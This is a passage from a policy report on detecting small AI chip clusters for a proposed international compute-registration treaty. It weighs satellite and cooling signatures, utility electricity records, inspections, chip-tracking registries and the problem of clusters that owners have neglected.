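| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
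| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Ten thousand chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building stands out. A hundred chips, however, fit inside a 12-metre container that looks like many others.

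A test of Joshua Clymer's Data Center Classifier (2025), a program for recognising data centres, fits this pattern. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are a very small sample, and a program that finds half of such sites would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time.

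The 10-megawatt limit depends mainly on this one study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Finding a data centre also does not show that it holds AI chips. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and many of them have few or no AI chips. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need permission to fly over the site, and their pictures show only the outside of the building.

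Koopmanschap and Barten add that if a state deliberately hid a site, outsiders could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### What electricity records can show

Electricity records can help find much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that sixteen H100s draw about 26 kilowatts, including their servers and cooling. An average American household draws about 1.2 kilowatts, so this cluster draws as much as about 20 homes. An inspector can therefore ignore home meters and look at businesses. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States draw more than 25 kilowatts on average.

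Inspectors can narrow the search by checking how steadily buildings use electricity. A building's load factor is its average load divided by its peak load. It is about 0.5 for a typical business that closes at night, and close to 1 for chips that work around the clock. Parshall checked buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts and found that only 6 of 796 with measured data had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share applied to the roughly 490,000 US buildings that use that much power, inspectors would have about 3,700 to look into. A simulation of US buildings suggests fewer than ten, but it produces too few buildings with steady loads. The true number is probably between these figures.

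This check still needs testing on smaller buildings, because a sixteen-chip site draws only about half of the 50 kilowatts. It also works best for chips in use, because idle chips draw much less power. A forgotten, idle cluster's power use could look like that of an ordinary office.

Nor can a meter single out a small cluster in a large building, such as a laboratory's servers on a university campus. This matters for deliberate violations too, because *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* finds that developers could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold with sites below every proposed registration limit, though at a higher cost. Parshall estimated how many random inspections would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site of such a run within two years:

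| Size of training run | Inspections a year |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 40,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 6,700 |
| 10^27 FLOP | about 800 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency OSHA carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Parshall's estimates assume that inspectors always recognise the chips when they visit the right place, so the real numbers could be higher.

These numbers apply to one organisation with several sites, where finding one site can lead to the others. Random inspections are much worse at finding neglected clusters, because these are unrelated to one another. Suppose 130 organisations each have one unregistered sixteen-chip cluster, spread over the roughly 235,000 US sites that Parshall considers large enough for such a cluster to blend in. Under the IAEA's sampling formula, about 5,350 visits would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one cluster,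 but they would find only three of the 130 on average.

Parshall also tested whether monitors on local power lines could detect chips without data from customers' meters. They sometimes could, but false alarms are a serious problem. The United States has about 200,000 of these lines, so one false alarm per line per day would produce about six million a month.

### Hidden loads that utilities have found

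Utilities have found loads of this size and smaller, as Parshall's examples show. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, and each site used roughly as much power as sixteen H100s. The electricity company, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and later compared the power entering each local line with the power its customers paid for. It reports that theft fell by more than 80 per cent. The smart meters probably caused most of the drop, since theft had been falling for years before the line-by-line comparison began.

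Chelan County's utility had identified 28 unauthorised cryptocurrency operations by March 2018. Malaysia's national utility used smart meters to detect 5,133 electricity thefts of all kinds between 2021 and 2025. Utilities can also inspect on a large scale. Spain's Endesa made about 428,000 inspections in 2024 and found theft in about 17 per cent of them. However, checking a meter is quicker than searching a building for chips.

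Almost all of these cases involved theft or a business running on a household tariff, so the utility was losing money and had a reason to look. Somebody usually pays for a forgotten AI cluster's electricity, so BC Hydro's comparison would not reveal it, because both totals would include its power. A utility would have to look for unusual patterns among customers who pay their bills, and it probably won't do that unless a regulator asks.

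Privacy law may limit a regulator's use of electricity records. Sacramento's utility repeatedly gave police the addresses of homes with high electricity use. According to court filings, the cut-off was 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month by 2023, an average of only 3.8 kilowatts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued over the practice. A search for AI clusters could exclude home data. Parshall notes that US law gives businesses less protection from searches than homes, and that officials can use administrative warrants. But business electricity records could reveal when a factory runs or how busy a company is. Utilities could reveal less by doing the analysis themselves and passing on only the addresses that need a visit.

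### A register of clusters above sixteen chips

The sixteen-chip limit comes from a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop companies and states from building AI much smarter than humans until it is safe to do so. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

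The draft treaty covers any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s, or more than their combined 1,280 GB of memory. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, so they aren't covered, but a third in the same building would bring all three under the treaty. The AMD server that ran Kimi K3 has only eight accelerators, but it is covered because they have almost 2,500 GB of memory.

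Scher and colleagues chose the limit of sixteen H100s because of how long training would take. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring would start, and two years to reach 10^24, above which the treaty would ban training. The limit also spares hobbyists, since sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Other proposals set much looser limits. Two that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would start regulating at about 100 and 1,000 H100s.

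Each country would have to register the chips in every covered cluster with a central body, giving their location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days. It would also have to move the chips into monitored facilities or allow monitoring at their existing sites. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, so an owner couldn't remove a cluster from the register just because nobody used it any more.

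The deadlines in the draft don't quite fit together. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to find and register all covered clusters, but an appendix sets a slower timetable:

| Clusters larger than | Target for finding them |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100s | Day 10 |
| 100 H100s | Day 100 |
| 16 H100s | Within two years |

The appendix's longer deadline seems more realistic, because the smallest clusters are the hardest to find. Under the shorter deadline, many honest countries would probably submit an incomplete register.

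For clusters of about sixteen chips, Scher and colleagues expect governments to rely mainly on compulsory reporting, offers to buy or store chips, and investigations of illegal trade. They rate sales records and inspections as less reliable at this size, and they think satellites would not help. They saw no use for electricity monitoring for clusters below 10,000 H100s. Parshall's later results suggest that it can be useful for smaller clusters, at least for a government with access to its own country's meters.

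### Tracking chips or searching for sites

A government could follow chips from the factory to their final owner instead of searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart prefer this approach, partly because a site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, which is too little to stand out reliably. A search for data centres would also turn up mostly irrelevant buildings. In 2024 more than 80 per cent of data centres' power went to work other than AI, and some of the buildings are closed to foreign inspectors because they hold classified government systems.

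Chip production is much easier to watch because there are few factories and they depend on few suppliers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only one makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. A registry could therefore record each new chip before its first sale.

But this doesn't help find the millions of chips already sold. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) judges it much easier to track new production than to find existing chips. Smuggled chips are especially hard to find because they may leave no formal sales records. New chips will eventually outnumber the old ones, but Scher and colleagues point out that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A hundred thousand old chips can do the same work whether there are 20 million others or 200 million.

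The two methods work best together, as Scher and Thiergart also conclude. If every new chip is registered immediately, a country has to search thoroughly for old ones only once. Registering new chips now makes sense even without a treaty, because every unregistered sale adds to the number of chips that somebody may later have to find. For chips already sold, a government can start with manufacturers' and dealers' records from the past few years and search buildings only when those records don't show where the chips went.

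### How much neglect could explain

Owners are unlikely to have forgotten most of the million or so AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for, because a million chips is roughly 5 per cent of the world's total and would have cost about $31 billion at the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s. Smuggling more plausibly explains a large part of the gap, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Many of the rest probably belong to firms and public bodies that use them openly but don't publish the details.

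Even a little neglect could matter under a sixteen-chip limit. If owners had lost track of one chip in a thousand, that would be about 20,000 chips. These could make up more than 1,200 clusters of sixteen, each an error in the register.

There is little evidence about who might have such clusters. Universities are an obvious possibility because research groups often buy their own equipment. One of the four sites that Clymer's program missed was a small university cluster, but that shows only that the cluster was hard to recognise, not that anyone had forgotten it. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could easily get records of academic purchases.

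A case from China shows that institutions can lose track of what their machines are doing. Officials in Jiangsu province used network traffic to find 4,502 internet addresses involved in cryptocurrency mining. According to Parshall, about 21 per cent belonged to public bodies, universities or firms whose machines intruders had hijacked. Nothing suggests that the machines were AI clusters.

A bankruptcy is more likely to make ownership records out of date than to leave chips running for years. Whoever winds up the company has good reason to find expensive chips and sell them to repay creditors. The manufacturer's records will then name a company that no longer exists, and an investigator will need the sale documents to find the new owner.

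Older chips that change hands are probably the most likely to go missing through neglect. An A100 with 80 GB of memory costs about $7,000, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. Seventeen of them together have more than 1,280 GB of memory, so the draft treaty would cover a cluster worth only about $120,000. Its owner has less reason to keep careful records than the owner of new H100s, and someone who bought it second-hand may not know it needs registering.

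Owners who don't know about the registration rule could be a bigger problem than owners who forget their machines. Only about a third of the EU's estimated data centres had reported their energy use by June 2025, although some were too small to be required to report. If small AI clusters were registered at a similar rate, neglect could account for most unregistered clusters but only a small share of unregistered chips, because most chips are in large data centres.

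Governments can deal with most of this neglect for less than it costs to send inspectors. They can write to everyone in the sales records, explain the limit with examples of common servers, and accept late declarations without penalty for a few months. Buying old and broken chips, as Scher and colleagues suggest, would give owners a reason to search their storerooms. Inspectors could then concentrate on buyers who don't reply or whose answers don't match the sales records.
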